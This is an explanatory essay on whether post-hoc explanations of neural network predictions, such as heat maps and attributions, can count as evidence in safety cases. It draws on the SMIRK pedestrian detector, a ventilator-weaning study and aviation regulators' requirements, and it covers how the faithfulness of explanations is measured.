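# Explanations of neural network predictions as safety evidence: deadlines, faithfulness and how to test an explanation

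## Neural networks, explanations and safety cases

A neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. A training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, until the outputs fit the examples. Engineers put such networks into cars and medical devices, and would like to put them into aircraft. A wrong output can kill in any of these settings, so these industries first expect a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The network's internal numbers mean little to a human reader, so researchers have built programs called explainers. An explainer takes a trained network and one of its outputs and produces a post-hoc explanation of that output, often a heat map over an image or a ranking of the inputs. Whether explanations can serve as evidence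 in a safety case depends on what an explainer computes and what a safety case needs.

### The pedestrian detector

SMIRK, an emergency brake that responds automatically to pedestrians on country roads, is a good example because its code, its image data and the complete safety case for its machine-learning part were all published with *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022). SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. Its operational design domain, the conditions it was built for, is deliberately narrow: a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

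A radar tracks objects in front of the car. When an object is less than four seconds from collision, SMIRK sends the newest camera image to a neural network, an off-the-shelf object detector with about 7.5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The network draws a box around any pedestrian it finds and gives the box a confidence score. SMIRK accepts boxes that score above 0.448. A second network, the anomaly detector, then compresses the contents of the box and tries to rebuild them. A poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unlike the training data, and SMIRK will not brake for it. If the detection also passes some hand-written sanity checks, such as whether the pedestrian is on the ground, SMIRK brakes fully.

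Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. The system may miss a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal, though the driver can still brake. It may also brake for a "ghost", such as an animal or a traffic cone. This can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it.

The detector predicts a conditional probability, which is how likely a box is to contain a pedestrian given the pixels in the image. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) describes how a network computes this probability. Each layer takes in data, transforms it and passes the result to further layers, and the last layer's output is the prediction. To train the network, developers collect images, label them with the correct boxes, and use an optimisation procedure to adjust the network's parameters so that those labels become as probable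 as possible. The network learns a large set of correlations between pixels and boxes, without developers specifying facts such as that pedestrians have legs.

### Why the features do not trace back to a requirement

In conventional safety-critical software, an engineer can trace a written requirement to the code that fulfils it. This is not possible with the pedestrian detector, because there is no adequate written requirement. Nobody can specify what pedestrians look like, in all their variety and down to the pixels, well enough for a rule-based program to recognise one every time, which is why the developers used a neural network.

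Willers and colleagues, who work at the car supplier Bosch, list "incomprehensible behavior" among nine safety concerns about deep networks. They argue that a network extracts its own features from the data and combines them non-linearly, so people can hardly derive a causal relation between the input and the prediction. Unlike some models, a deep object detector is not readable by design.

This blocks some ordinary tools of safety engineering. Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event, here "the car does not brake for a pedestrian", and works backwards through its possible causes, such as failed brakes, a radar that reported nothing or a detector that missed the pedestrian. It continues until it reaches causes that an engineer can design out or put a probability on. An engineer can trace a brake failure to valves and wires, but can't trace the detector's miss in the same way, because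 no engineer can say which of its 7.5 million parameters handle people in dark coats. Common cause analysis, the search for a single cause that could defeat several safeguards at once, has the same problem. SMIRK's detector and its anomaly detector learned from the same pool of images, and nobody can tell by inspecting them which weaknesses they share.

The claim is an argument from engineering experience, not an experimental result, and its authors hedge it by calling the task of finding the causes of failure "difficult and sometimes infeasible". They also distinguish concerns that lead directly to bad performance, such as training data that do not resemble the real world, from concerns about a black-box quality that makes safety hard to assess. Incomprehensibility is in the second group, because an incomprehensible detector may be excellent but hard to prove so.

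### When nothing has broken

Suppose the car fails to brake and somebody is hurt. A memory chip may have corrupted the image, or a programmer's mistake may have dropped every tenth frame. ISO 26262, the car industry's established standard for functional safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctions like these. It is also possible that every chip and every line of code worked as intended and the network still produced no box around the pedestrian. That case falls under ISO 21448, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality". *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a later and longer version of the Bosch list, describes ISO 21448's scope as the safety of an "otherwise fault-free system".

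ISO 21448 describes how such a system can cause harm, and Abrecht and colleagues apply its model to neural networks. A triggering condition in the world activates a functional insufficiency in the network, which produces a wrong output that may lead to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. In independent testing, for example, SMIRK's detector found 99.8 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres, but only 84 percent of those at the edge of the picture, entering or leaving the field of view. Here the triggering condition is a partly visible body, the insufficiency is the network's weakness on partial bodies, and the wrong output is the missing bounding box. Whether the car then hits the pedestrian depends on the next few frames.

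The repair also differs, because an engineer can replace a faulty chip, but an insufficiency has no faulty part. The engineer instead has to find out which conditions trigger it, and Willers and colleagues call this understanding a prerequisite for meeting the standard. They say it is hard to gain because people break a difficult scene down into lighting, objects and positions, while the network operates on pixel values. The network may therefore fail under conditions that a person would not think to test. An explainer that revealed those conditions would be very useful.

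### How the explainers work

Most commonly used explainers produce an attribution, which scores each input feature by its influence on the output. The input is $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, where each of the $d$ features is a pixel or a patch of the image, and $f(x)$ is the detector's confidence in one particular box.

The simplest attribution is a gradient map, which scores each pixel by the partial derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$, the rate at which the confidence changes for a very small change in that pixel. One backward pass through the network computes all the scores. The method can miss important inputs when the network's output levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the only input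 gets a score of zero.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method of the same name that uses a layer deeper inside the network. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of coarse grids, each of which shows how strongly the layer responds to some learned pattern at each location. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the score over it, adds the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to cover the photograph. The viewer sees a blurry patch of colour, ideally over the pedestrian.

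Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, deals with the levelling-off. It compares the input with a baseline that stands for the absence of any signal, typically an all-black image, and adds up the gradients along the way from one to the other:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\mathrm{IG}_i(x)$ is the score of feature $i$, $x_i$ is its value in the image, $x'$ is the baseline and $x'_i$ is the value of feature $i$ in the baseline. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, it moves along the straight line from the baseline to the image, and the fraction is the gradient at each point. In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0, the integral is one half and the factor in front is 2, so the input gets the correct score of 1. In general, the scores of all features add up to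 $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference in confidence between the image and the baseline. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the total change along the line is the sum of the changes that each feature contributes.

The choice of baseline can distort the scores, however. If a pixel has the same value in the image and the baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero, and so is the pixel's score. With a black baseline, the pixels of a pedestrian's perfectly black coat therefore score zero, however much the detector relies on them.

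The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features and the payoff is the detector's confidence:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

In this formula, $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$, $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, $S$ is any group of features that leaves out $i$, $|S|$ is the number of features in that group, and the exclamation mark denotes the factorial. The value function $v(S)$ is the detector's output when only the features in $S$ are present, so the square bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the group. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ if the features are added in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change a feature makes over all possible orders.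 The number of groups doubles with every feature, so programs mostly estimate the value from a sample. SHAP is the best-known family of such methods.

The formula does not specify what it means for a patch of an image to be absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets out the main options. A program can replace the missing features with reference values, or it can average over their likely values, estimated from the data given the features that remain. The two agree only when features are statistically independent, which neighbouring parts of a photograph are not.

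LIME makes many copies of the image with different parts masked out, runs the detector on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. With one choice of weights, and no preference for simpler fits, this procedure yields the Shapley values.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, which makes it different from an attribution. For example, a detector that missed a pedestrian would have found them if their coat had been lighter.

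Sarpong and Commey use a toy detector to show how much an attribution can depend on its settings. The detector outputs the product $x_1 x_2$, where $x_1$ is 1 if a head is visible and $x_2$ is 1 if legs are visible, so it fires only when both are. Against a baseline with neither, integrated gradients gives each feature a half. So does the Shapley value, because whichever feature is added second changes the output from 0 to 1. If the baseline is instead an image with a head but no legs, integrated gradients gives the head nothing and the legs everything, even though the detector and the photograph are the same. Methods can also disagree on the same baseline. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, which rise from zero to 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that stops at 1, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring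 either answer seems "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", so a safety engineer needs to know a heat map's settings before using it to draw conclusions about the detector.

### What a safety case looks like

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, structure their safety arguments as claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is a test result, an analysis or a record. The argument is the reason the evidence should persuade someone of the claim. Claims usually rest on narrower claims, forming a tree with evidence at the tips.

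At the top of SMIRK's tree stands the claim that the pedestrian recognition component satisfies its safety requirements within the operational design domain. One branch, on missed pedestrians, runs roughly as follows:

- Claim: the component misses no more than 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- Argument: a test on images that had no influence on training, run by engineers who did not develop the network, is a fair measure of this, provided that the images represent the domain.
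- Evidence: on the verification set of 208,884 images, the detector and anomaly detector together missed 3.2 percent within that distance.

The number counts as safety evidence only because somebody can defend its reliability. Most of the work in the branch goes into that defence, which relies on separate images, separate engineers and an inspection of the data requirements. Even for this toy domain, the full case needs 34 documents and other artefacts.

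It also has a weakness involving one kind of pedestrian. Without the anomaly detector, the miss rate within 50 metres was only 0.18 percent. The anomaly detector removed nearly all the false alarms within 80 metres but added 2,762 missed pedestrians. By Borg and colleagues' counts, 2,546 of these were images of one figure, a male construction worker. The three figures in the verification set appear about equally often, so SMIRK missed the worker in more than 8 percent of his images at close range, although its average miss rate meets the 7 percent limit. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian in the simulated drives, including four runs with the construction worker, so the misses may matter little. But an engineer cannot tell from the test results whether the anomaly detector reacted to his clothes, his outline or something in the simulator's rendering. SMIRK's networks do not produce explanations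 of their outputs, and none of the 34 artefacts is a post-hoc explanation.

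## How an explanation could count as evidence of safety

SMIRK's developers could add explanations to their safety case. They might run Grad-CAM on the detector for 300 images with pedestrians, find that the colour falls on the pedestrian's body every time, and offer this as a reason to believe that SMIRK will rarely miss anybody. The heat maps do not support that belief by themselves. The developers would need an argument with four premises:

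1. The heat maps match the detector, so its output really depends on the coloured regions.
2. The coloured regions contain the features that a pedestrian detector ought to use.
3. The 300 images represent the operational design domain.
4. A detector that uses the right features throughout the domain is less likely to miss a pedestrian.

The developers also have to state which hazard their argument addresses. If the hazard were braking for a "ghost", they would need heat maps of animals and traffic cones rather than pedestrians.

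### The premises applied to the pedestrian detector

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does with a given input. The developers can test it by blurring parts of the images. If the explanation is faithful, blurring the coloured region should lower the detector's confidence more than blurring a region of the same size elsewhere. The developers also have to be sure that they are explaining the right thing, which can be difficult.

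An attribution explains the detector's confidence in a box, but when the detector misses a pedestrian, it outputs no box. To explain the miss, the developers would have to find a candidate box for the pedestrian that fell below the confidence threshold of 0.448, if one exists, and explain that box instead. Heat maps of successful detections are much easier to produce, but they describe cases where the hazard did not occur.

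The object detector is also only one part of the component. More than nine in ten of the misses within 50 metres came from the anomaly detector, including most of those involving the construction worker. A perfectly faithful heat map of the object detector would not explain any of the anomaly detector's misses.

Developers have to use their judgement to decide whether a feature is the right one, because they have no specification to check it against. Most people would accept a pedestrian's legs and reject a patch of sky. A shadow at the pedestrian's feet is harder to judge. It is good evidence that somebody is standing there, and it may well improve the results in SMIRK's domain of clear daylight, but a detector that depends on it will do worse under cloud.

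The worst case is a spurious feature, which predicts the right answer in the data but not reliably in the world. SMIRK's images all come from a simulator, so an obvious candidate is some quirk in how the simulator draws human outlines. A heat map could not expose this, because the quirk and the person occupy the same pixels. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* that the highlighted regions of an image may not correspond to concepts that mean anything to people. For images, they see more promise in methods that measure how much a prediction depends on a concept experts defined beforehand. For the detector, that concept could be "legs" or "reflective clothing". The developers should write down which features they will accept, and why those features are reliable outside the simulator, before they look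 at any explanations. Otherwise they can find a justification for nearly every heat map.

The premise about representative images is partly a matter of statistics. Suppose the developers draw their images at random, instead of picking ones that make good illustrations, and suppose the detector relies on something it should not in a fraction $p$ of all cases. The chance that $n$ random images include none of those cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for $p$ gives

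$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so 300 clean heat maps give the developers 95 percent confidence that bad cases make up no more than about 1 percent of the total. That is too coarse for a detector that missed only 0.18 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres. Even if a single wrong feature caused all of its close-range misses, and showed up plainly in the heat map each time, 300 random close-range images would have a 58 percent chance of including none of them. Bringing the bound down to 0.18 percent takes about 1,660 heat maps, and a person has to look at every one.

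Random sampling also cannot reach conditions that the image collection leaves out. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks for aviation, argues that no finite set of ordinary tests can certify correct behaviour over a large input space. Europe's aviation regulator still wants evidence that the operational design domain contains no safety gaps. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), the regulator suggests dividing the domain into small boxes, one for each combination of conditions, and checking the data and the model's stability in each box. Ten conditions, such as distance, walking speed and height of the sun, with five ranges each, would give $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, boxes. SMIRK's whole verification set of 208,884 images could reach at most about 2 percent of them,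 and 300 heat maps would reach almost none.

Explanations are most attractive for cases outside the test set. A test score covers only the tested images, so it can't give developers a reason to expect the detector to work on new pedestrians. Knowing that the detector relied on the shape of the human body would give them one. But they would have to know this about the detector in general, and an attribution is about a single image.

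The last step, from the right features to fewer missed pedestrians, can fail even if every earlier step holds. SMIRK, for example, is weak at the edge of the picture, where a detector that correctly relies on heads and legs may miss somebody whose head and legs are outside the frame. A detector that relies on the wrong features may still do no harm if the domain is narrow enough.

Bayes' rule shows how much support the heat maps could give. Let $C$ be the claim that the detector stays within its limit for missed pedestrians, and $E$ the observation that its heat maps look right. Then

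$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(\text{not } C \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)}$$

The left side is the odds of the claim after the developers have seen the heat maps, and the last fraction is the odds before. The fraction in between compares how often good and bad detectors produce heat maps that look right, and it determines how much the heat maps change the odds. If 95 out of 100 good detectors and 80 out of 100 bad ones produce such maps, the fraction is 1.19, and a developer who started at even odds ends up 54 percent sure of the claim. If only 5 out of 100 bad detectors produced them, the fraction would be 19 and the developer would end up 95 percent sure.

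I made these numbers up for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones for SMIRK.

To estimate how often faulty detectors produce reassuring heat maps, somebody would have to train many detectors, some with known faults, and count how many of the faulty ones produce such maps.

### Four uses for an explanation

Not every use of an explanation needs all four premises, and looking for faults needs very little. Suppose an explanation of the anomaly detector suggests that it reacts to the construction worker's clothes. The engineer can give the simulated figure different clothes and run the test again. If the misses disappear, the new test result goes into the safety case, and the explanation has only saved time. If they don't, the engineer has lost some time, but safety is no worse. Willers and colleagues worry about incomprehensible networks, but they count explanation methods among the ways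 to reduce the problem. In the safety case, this use supports a claim about the process, namely that the developers searched for causes of failure and corrected the ones they found. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence unless the developers can show that their explainer tends to find faults when there are some.

When developers present the explanations to a certifier, the outside assessor who decides whether to accept the system, they offer them as a reason to believe that the detector relies on acceptable features throughout its domain. No later test will catch errors in the heat maps, so this use needs the whole argument.

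An operator, such as a doctor or a pilot, sees the explanation next to the system's output and decides whether to act on that output. The safety claim is then that operators who see explanations reject more of the wrong outputs without also rejecting more of the right ones. The claim is about people and a machine working together, so the evidence has to come from experiments with people. A faithful explanation doesn't support this claim if nobody understands it. SMIRK brakes by itself, so it has no operator to use explanations this way.

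An accident investigator wants to know why the system failed on one occasion, so the explanation has to be faithful for that exact input, but the case need not be representative. To check a counterfactual explanation directly, the investigator needs the recorded image and the version of the network that was in the car. If the explanation attributes the miss to a dark coat, the investigator can lighten the coat in the image and run the detector again. This supports a useful claim in the safety case, that the manufacturer will be able to learn from accidents, but it does not make the first accident less likely.

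### A template for the argument

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, turned considerations like these into a template that developers can fill in. It uses the Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety arguments as boxes and arrows. The top box holds the claim that the model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. "Model", "interpretable" and "context" are blanks, and developers must first say why they need interpretability. Ward and Habli give two safety reasons: to find out what went wrong after harm occurs, and to predict and prevent future harm.

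Three branches support the top claim. The claim in the method branch is that the explainer gives the right type of explanation and is faithful enough for the purpose. The claim in the context branch is that the explanation reaches the right audience, in the right setting and at the right time. For example, a diagnostic system may have to provide a doctor with an explanation of every prediction, while an autonomous car may have to provide one only after an incident. The claim in the format branch is that the audience can understand the explanation's format.

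Ward and Habli also want the argument to develop alongside the system. Explanations can help developers find weaknesses in the data while they collect it, guide the model's design during training, and expose the model's weaknesses during verification. Once the system is in use, people need explanations to understand individual decisions.

Ward and Habli's worked example is a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease with two neural networks. The first network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and the second turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Eye doctors work in much the same order, so they can check the map against the scan and catch errors in it. Ward and Habli consider the map faithful by definition, because it is an actual step in the computation rather than a later reconstruction. This is correct, but both networks remain unexplained, and if the second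 draws a wrong conclusion from a correct map, a doctor can't tell why by looking at the map.

The template covers faithfulness and the needs of different audiences well. But its top claim is that the model is interpretable, and it relies on the wider safety case to connect interpretability to safety. SMIRK's developers could complete the template for their heat maps and still have no argument that the car will hit fewer people.

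### A worked case: taking patients off a ventilator

Jia and colleagues connect explanations to a safety requirement. They trained a convolutional neural network on MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, to predict whether an intensive-care patient on a ventilator will be ready to have the breathing tube removed within the next hour. Doctors who remove the tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while leaving it in too long causes discomfort and prolongs the risk of complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement is that the prediction is "timely".

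Jia and colleagues first compared the network with simpler models, using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of the two groups of patients. The network scored 0.923, logistic regression 0.827 and a decision tree 0.808. People can read the two simpler models without an explainer. Jia and colleagues chose the network for its performance and used explainers to compensate for its being harder to read. They then included three kinds of explanation in the safety case, each to support a different claim.

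#### Choosing the training data

Some patients in the records needed the breathing tube again within 48 hours of its removal. Jia and colleagues suspected that these patients' records would teach the network to recommend removal too early, so they trained one network with those records and one without. Overall accuracy hardly differed. They then picked a test patient for whom the two networks gave different predictions. The patient needed to stay on the ventilator, but the network trained with those records wrongly predicted that the patient was ready to come off it.

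To find out which training patients had pushed the network towards this error, they used influence functions, which estimate what would happen if one training example counted slightly more:

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top}\, H_{\hat\theta}^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Here $z$ is a training patient, $z_{\text{test}}$ is the test patient, and $L$ is the loss, which measures how wrong the network is about a patient. The trained parameters are $\hat\theta$, and each $\nabla_\theta L$ describes how the loss changes with the parameters. The matrix $H_{\hat\theta}$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss, which describe how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the parameters. If $I$ is positive, giving $z$ more weight increases the loss on the test patient.

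Three of the fifteen most harmful training patients had a failed removal, and among the most influential patients with failed removals, more were harmful than helpful. Jia and colleagues therefore kept the network trained without such patients. The analysis supports the claim that this choice of model respects the safety requirement, but only weakly. It concerns one test patient, whom they chose because the networks disagreed, and whether three in fifteen is a lot depends on how common failed removals are in the training data. Still, a hint is often enough when looking for faults, and this one agreed with a medical suspicion they already had.

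#### Checking the features

DeepLIFT is an attribution method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, and passes the differences back to the input features. Jia and colleagues used each feature's lowest value as the reference and averaged the scores over the whole dataset. The patient's rating on a sedation and agitation scale scored highest, followed by the concentration of oxygen in the supplied air, then the ventilator's mode and two measures of airway pressure. Age, gender and ethnicity scored near zero.

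This ranking agrees with a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators and with the views of the clinicians the team consulted. That agreement supports the claim that the network's predictions have a valid clinical basis. The evidence that the network uses the right features is much stronger here than anything SMIRK's developers could offer, because pedestrian detection has no comparable written standard to check the features against.

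Faithfulness gets less attention in the safety case. It contains a separate claim that DeepLIFT is a reasonable choice, but the only support is the method's general advantages, such as its ability to handle outputs that have levelled off. No experiment shows that the scores match this network's behaviour. Averaging the scores can also hide a problem, because a network could rely on sensible features for most patients and on ethnicity for a few, and the average score for ethnicity would still be close to zero.

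#### Arguing that the network is robust

The third explainer, DiCE, searches for counterfactual explanations. Jia and colleagues applied it to a 78-year-old woman whom the network had scored at 0.93, where a score above 0.5 means ventilation should continue. DiCE found three altered versions of her record that lowered the score to 0.44, 0.17 and 0.36. The smallest alteration changed five features. Jia and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, because the network changes its answer only when much of the record changes. They add that one patient is not enough and mark this branch of the safety case as unfinished.

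Including more patients would not remove the main difficulty. A counterfactual shows that a certain change is enough to flip the prediction, but robustness requires that no smaller change will flip it, and a search that returns three examples cannot establish that. There is also reason to doubt it, because all three examples include a lower setting for one of the airway pressures, a different ventilator mode and a successful trial of breathing without help, and those changes alone might be enough.

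#### Useful but not sufficient

Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but cannot assure safety alone. The case must also show that the software is correctly built and gives the same prediction for the same input. The researchers see no role for explainers in this and leave it to established software engineering. The network would often also need clinical trials before a hospital could use it.

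Explanations also have limits. Researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate explainers, and Jia and colleagues mention two evaluations with different results for simple gradient maps. They also repeat computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong", since a completely faithful explanation could replace the model. Finally, an explanation describes what a model does without showing that the model is right to do it. Jia and colleagues respond that clinicians have to judge this themselves. Doctors can do so for a list of 25 medical measurements, most of which they use every day, but it is less clear who could do the same for the pixels of a camera image.

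### What regulators ask for

For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) builds on the existing standards for malfunctions and for the safety of the intended functionality, and calls for a safety argument about the AI components. An explanation could be part of the evidence in that argument, on the same terms as any other evidence. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI, treats transparency and explainability as one of the properties that affect a system's risk. Technical reports do not set requirements, but ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440, that would.

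The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone into more detail. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, sets out what the agency expects to require of companies that seek approval ("applicants"), though EASA stresses that the paper is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". For many of its numbered objectives, the paper includes an "anticipated means of compliance", which describes how an applicant could meet the objective.

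Objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09 cover explanations for engineers, authorities and accident investigators. The applicant should list who needs explanations (EXP-01) and what for (EXP-02). The purposes should include at least a stronger link between input and output, the detection of remaining bias, and the absence of unintended behaviour. The applicant should then choose and document suitable methods (EXP-03). For examples of methods, EASA refers to *CoDANN II*, a 2021 report it wrote with Daedalean, a company developing neural networks for aircraft. The examples include heat maps and local approximations such as LIME. EASA calls them illustrative and expects better techniques to emerge.

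The remaining objectives in this group show that EASA uses "explainability" broadly. The system should report how confident it is (EXP-04) and monitor whether its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within the specified limits (EXP-05 to EXP-07). The applicant should ensure that the monitoring results are recorded (EXP-08), along with the data investigators would need to explain the system's behaviour afterwards (EXP-09). On an aircraft, this means recording to memory that survives a crash. SMIRK's anomaly detector is a monitor of this kind, and it shows that a system could meet several "explainability" objectives without producing any post-hoc explanations.

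EASA regards evidence that the system performs as intended as a prerequisite for explainability, which would otherwise be "impractical". An applicant therefore cannot offer heat maps to make up for poor test results.

Objectives EXP-10 to EXP-19 concern the people who use the system in operation, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. Explanations should be clear and unambiguous (EXP-11) and help the user judge whether a decision is appropriate (EXP-12). Other objectives cover the level of detail and the timing. A false explanation could be clear, brief, timely and apparently helpful, and so meet all of these objectives. It is ruled out only by EXP-17, under which the applicant "should ensure the validity of the specified explanation" for each output relevant to the user's task.

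EASA gives no anticipated means of compliance for EXP-17. Several other objectives lack one too, but engineers already know how to record data or check that an input is within range. They have no comparable routine for checking that an explanation is valid. The problem was known before 2024. In their white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), engineers and researchers from the French-Canadian DEEL project found that methods for showing that an explanation is correct were lacking.

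EASA has since published two further documents. In November 2025 it released NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that it says contains "detailed specifications" on the trustworthiness of AI. On 3 June 2026 it released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which was open for comment until 12 August. In its announcement, EASA (2026) says the new issue extends the paper to further techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and to more autonomous systems. In September, EASA (2026) summarised both documents for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. The summary states that the level of explanation should suit "the safety and operational context" and suggests that authorities ask applicants how they handle explanations. Neither the announcement nor the summary mentions a way to check that an explanation is valid, but both are short and could easily have omitted this detail.

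The proposed rules are cautious in other respects. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article on NPA 2025-07, EASA says it will at first limit how safety-critical an AI system may be, and will not let safety-related systems keep learning in operation. A second notice will connect the general framework to existing aviation rules. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter. In the same article, it considers a "black box" unsuitable for aircraft and air traffic control if nobody can understand or track how it reaches its decisions. An applicant might respond by attaching an explainer to the network, but the pilots would have little reason to accept this until somebody shows that the explanations are valid.

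## Faithfulness: whether an explanation matches the model

EASA expects applicants to ensure that their explanations are valid but does not say how. Researchers have proposed many formulas for checking this. Most involve changing the model's input and comparing the resulting change in output with what the explanation implies. The same explanation can get the best possible score from one formula and the worst from another. An engineer who includes such a score in a safety case has to know what it measures and how well.

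### Faithful, convincing and correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness to the model from its plausibility, meaning how convincing people find it. Suppose a program made heat maps by outlining the human figure in every camera image, without using SMIRK's pedestrian detector. The heat maps would look convincing even for images in which the detector relied on the pedestrian's shadow. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasons.

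People also confuse whether an explanation is faithful with whether the model is correct. Suppose the detector mistakes a traffic cone for a pedestrian because the cone's reflective stripes resemble a safety vest, and the heat map highlights the stripes. The heat map is a faithful explanation of a wrong detection. An engineer who rejects it because stripes are no evidence of a pedestrian discards evidence of what caused the mistake. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) likewise warns against confusing a faithful explanation with the right argument for solving the task, which does not depend on how the model decided.

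These distinctions rule out some tests. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also advise against comparing explanations with the correct answers, since an explanation method must also work when the model's prediction is wrong. By this standard, the ventilator study's comparison with a clinical checklist tested whether the explanations made clinical sense, not whether they matched how the network made its predictions.

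An experiment with users doesn't show whether an explanation matches the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer for a text model that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this explainer because they would distrust predictions explained by punctuation, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model works. Such a result could support a safety claim about operators, but a certifier could not use it to conclude that the model relies on acceptable features.

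Jacovi and Goldberg, like Rudin, do not expect explainers to be perfectly faithful. They would rather measure how faithful an explainer is for a particular model, task or group of inputs. This suits safety engineering because a system is built for specific conditions. SMIRK's developers, for example, only need an explainer that works on rural roads in daylight.

### Three ways to measure faithfulness

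Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, use three published measures to show how much such measures can disagree. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the output being explained, such as the detector's confidence in a box. The explanation is either an attribution $\phi$ or a rationale $R$, a set of important features without scores. Developers can turn an attribution into a rationale by keeping only the highest-scoring features.

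Infidelity compares the change in output that the attribution predicts with the change that actually happens:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input. The predicted effect, $\phi^{\top} I$, is the sum of each feature's score times the amount subtracted from that feature. The square bracket contains the actual effect, and $\mathbb{E}_I$ is the average over many random changes. A perfect attribution has an infidelity of 0.

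Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to rationales:

$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R}) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

The input $x^{R}$ keeps only the features in the rationale, and $x^{\setminus R}$ keeps all the others. A good rationale has low sufficiency, meaning that the model's score hardly falls when only the rationale remains, and high comprehensiveness, meaning that the score falls a lot when the rationale is removed.

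The toy detector that looks for a head (feature 1) and legs (feature 2) shows how these can conflict. Both features are present, so the input is $(1,1)$, and deleting a feature sets it to 0. The detector outputs 1 if it fires and 0 otherwise. The explanation names only feature 1, the head.

| The detector fires if it finds | Output with head only | Output with legs only | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
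|---|---|---|---|---|
| a head OR legs | 1 | 1 | 0 (best) | 0 (worst) |
| a head AND legs | 0 | 0 | 1 (worst) | 1 (best) |

Sufficiency measures whether the head alone would have been enough, which is true for the OR detector but not for the AND detector. Comprehensiveness measures whether the detector needed the head. The AND detector did, but the legs would have been enough for the OR detector. All four scores are correct. They conflict because "the head" can mean either that the head was enough or that it was necessary.

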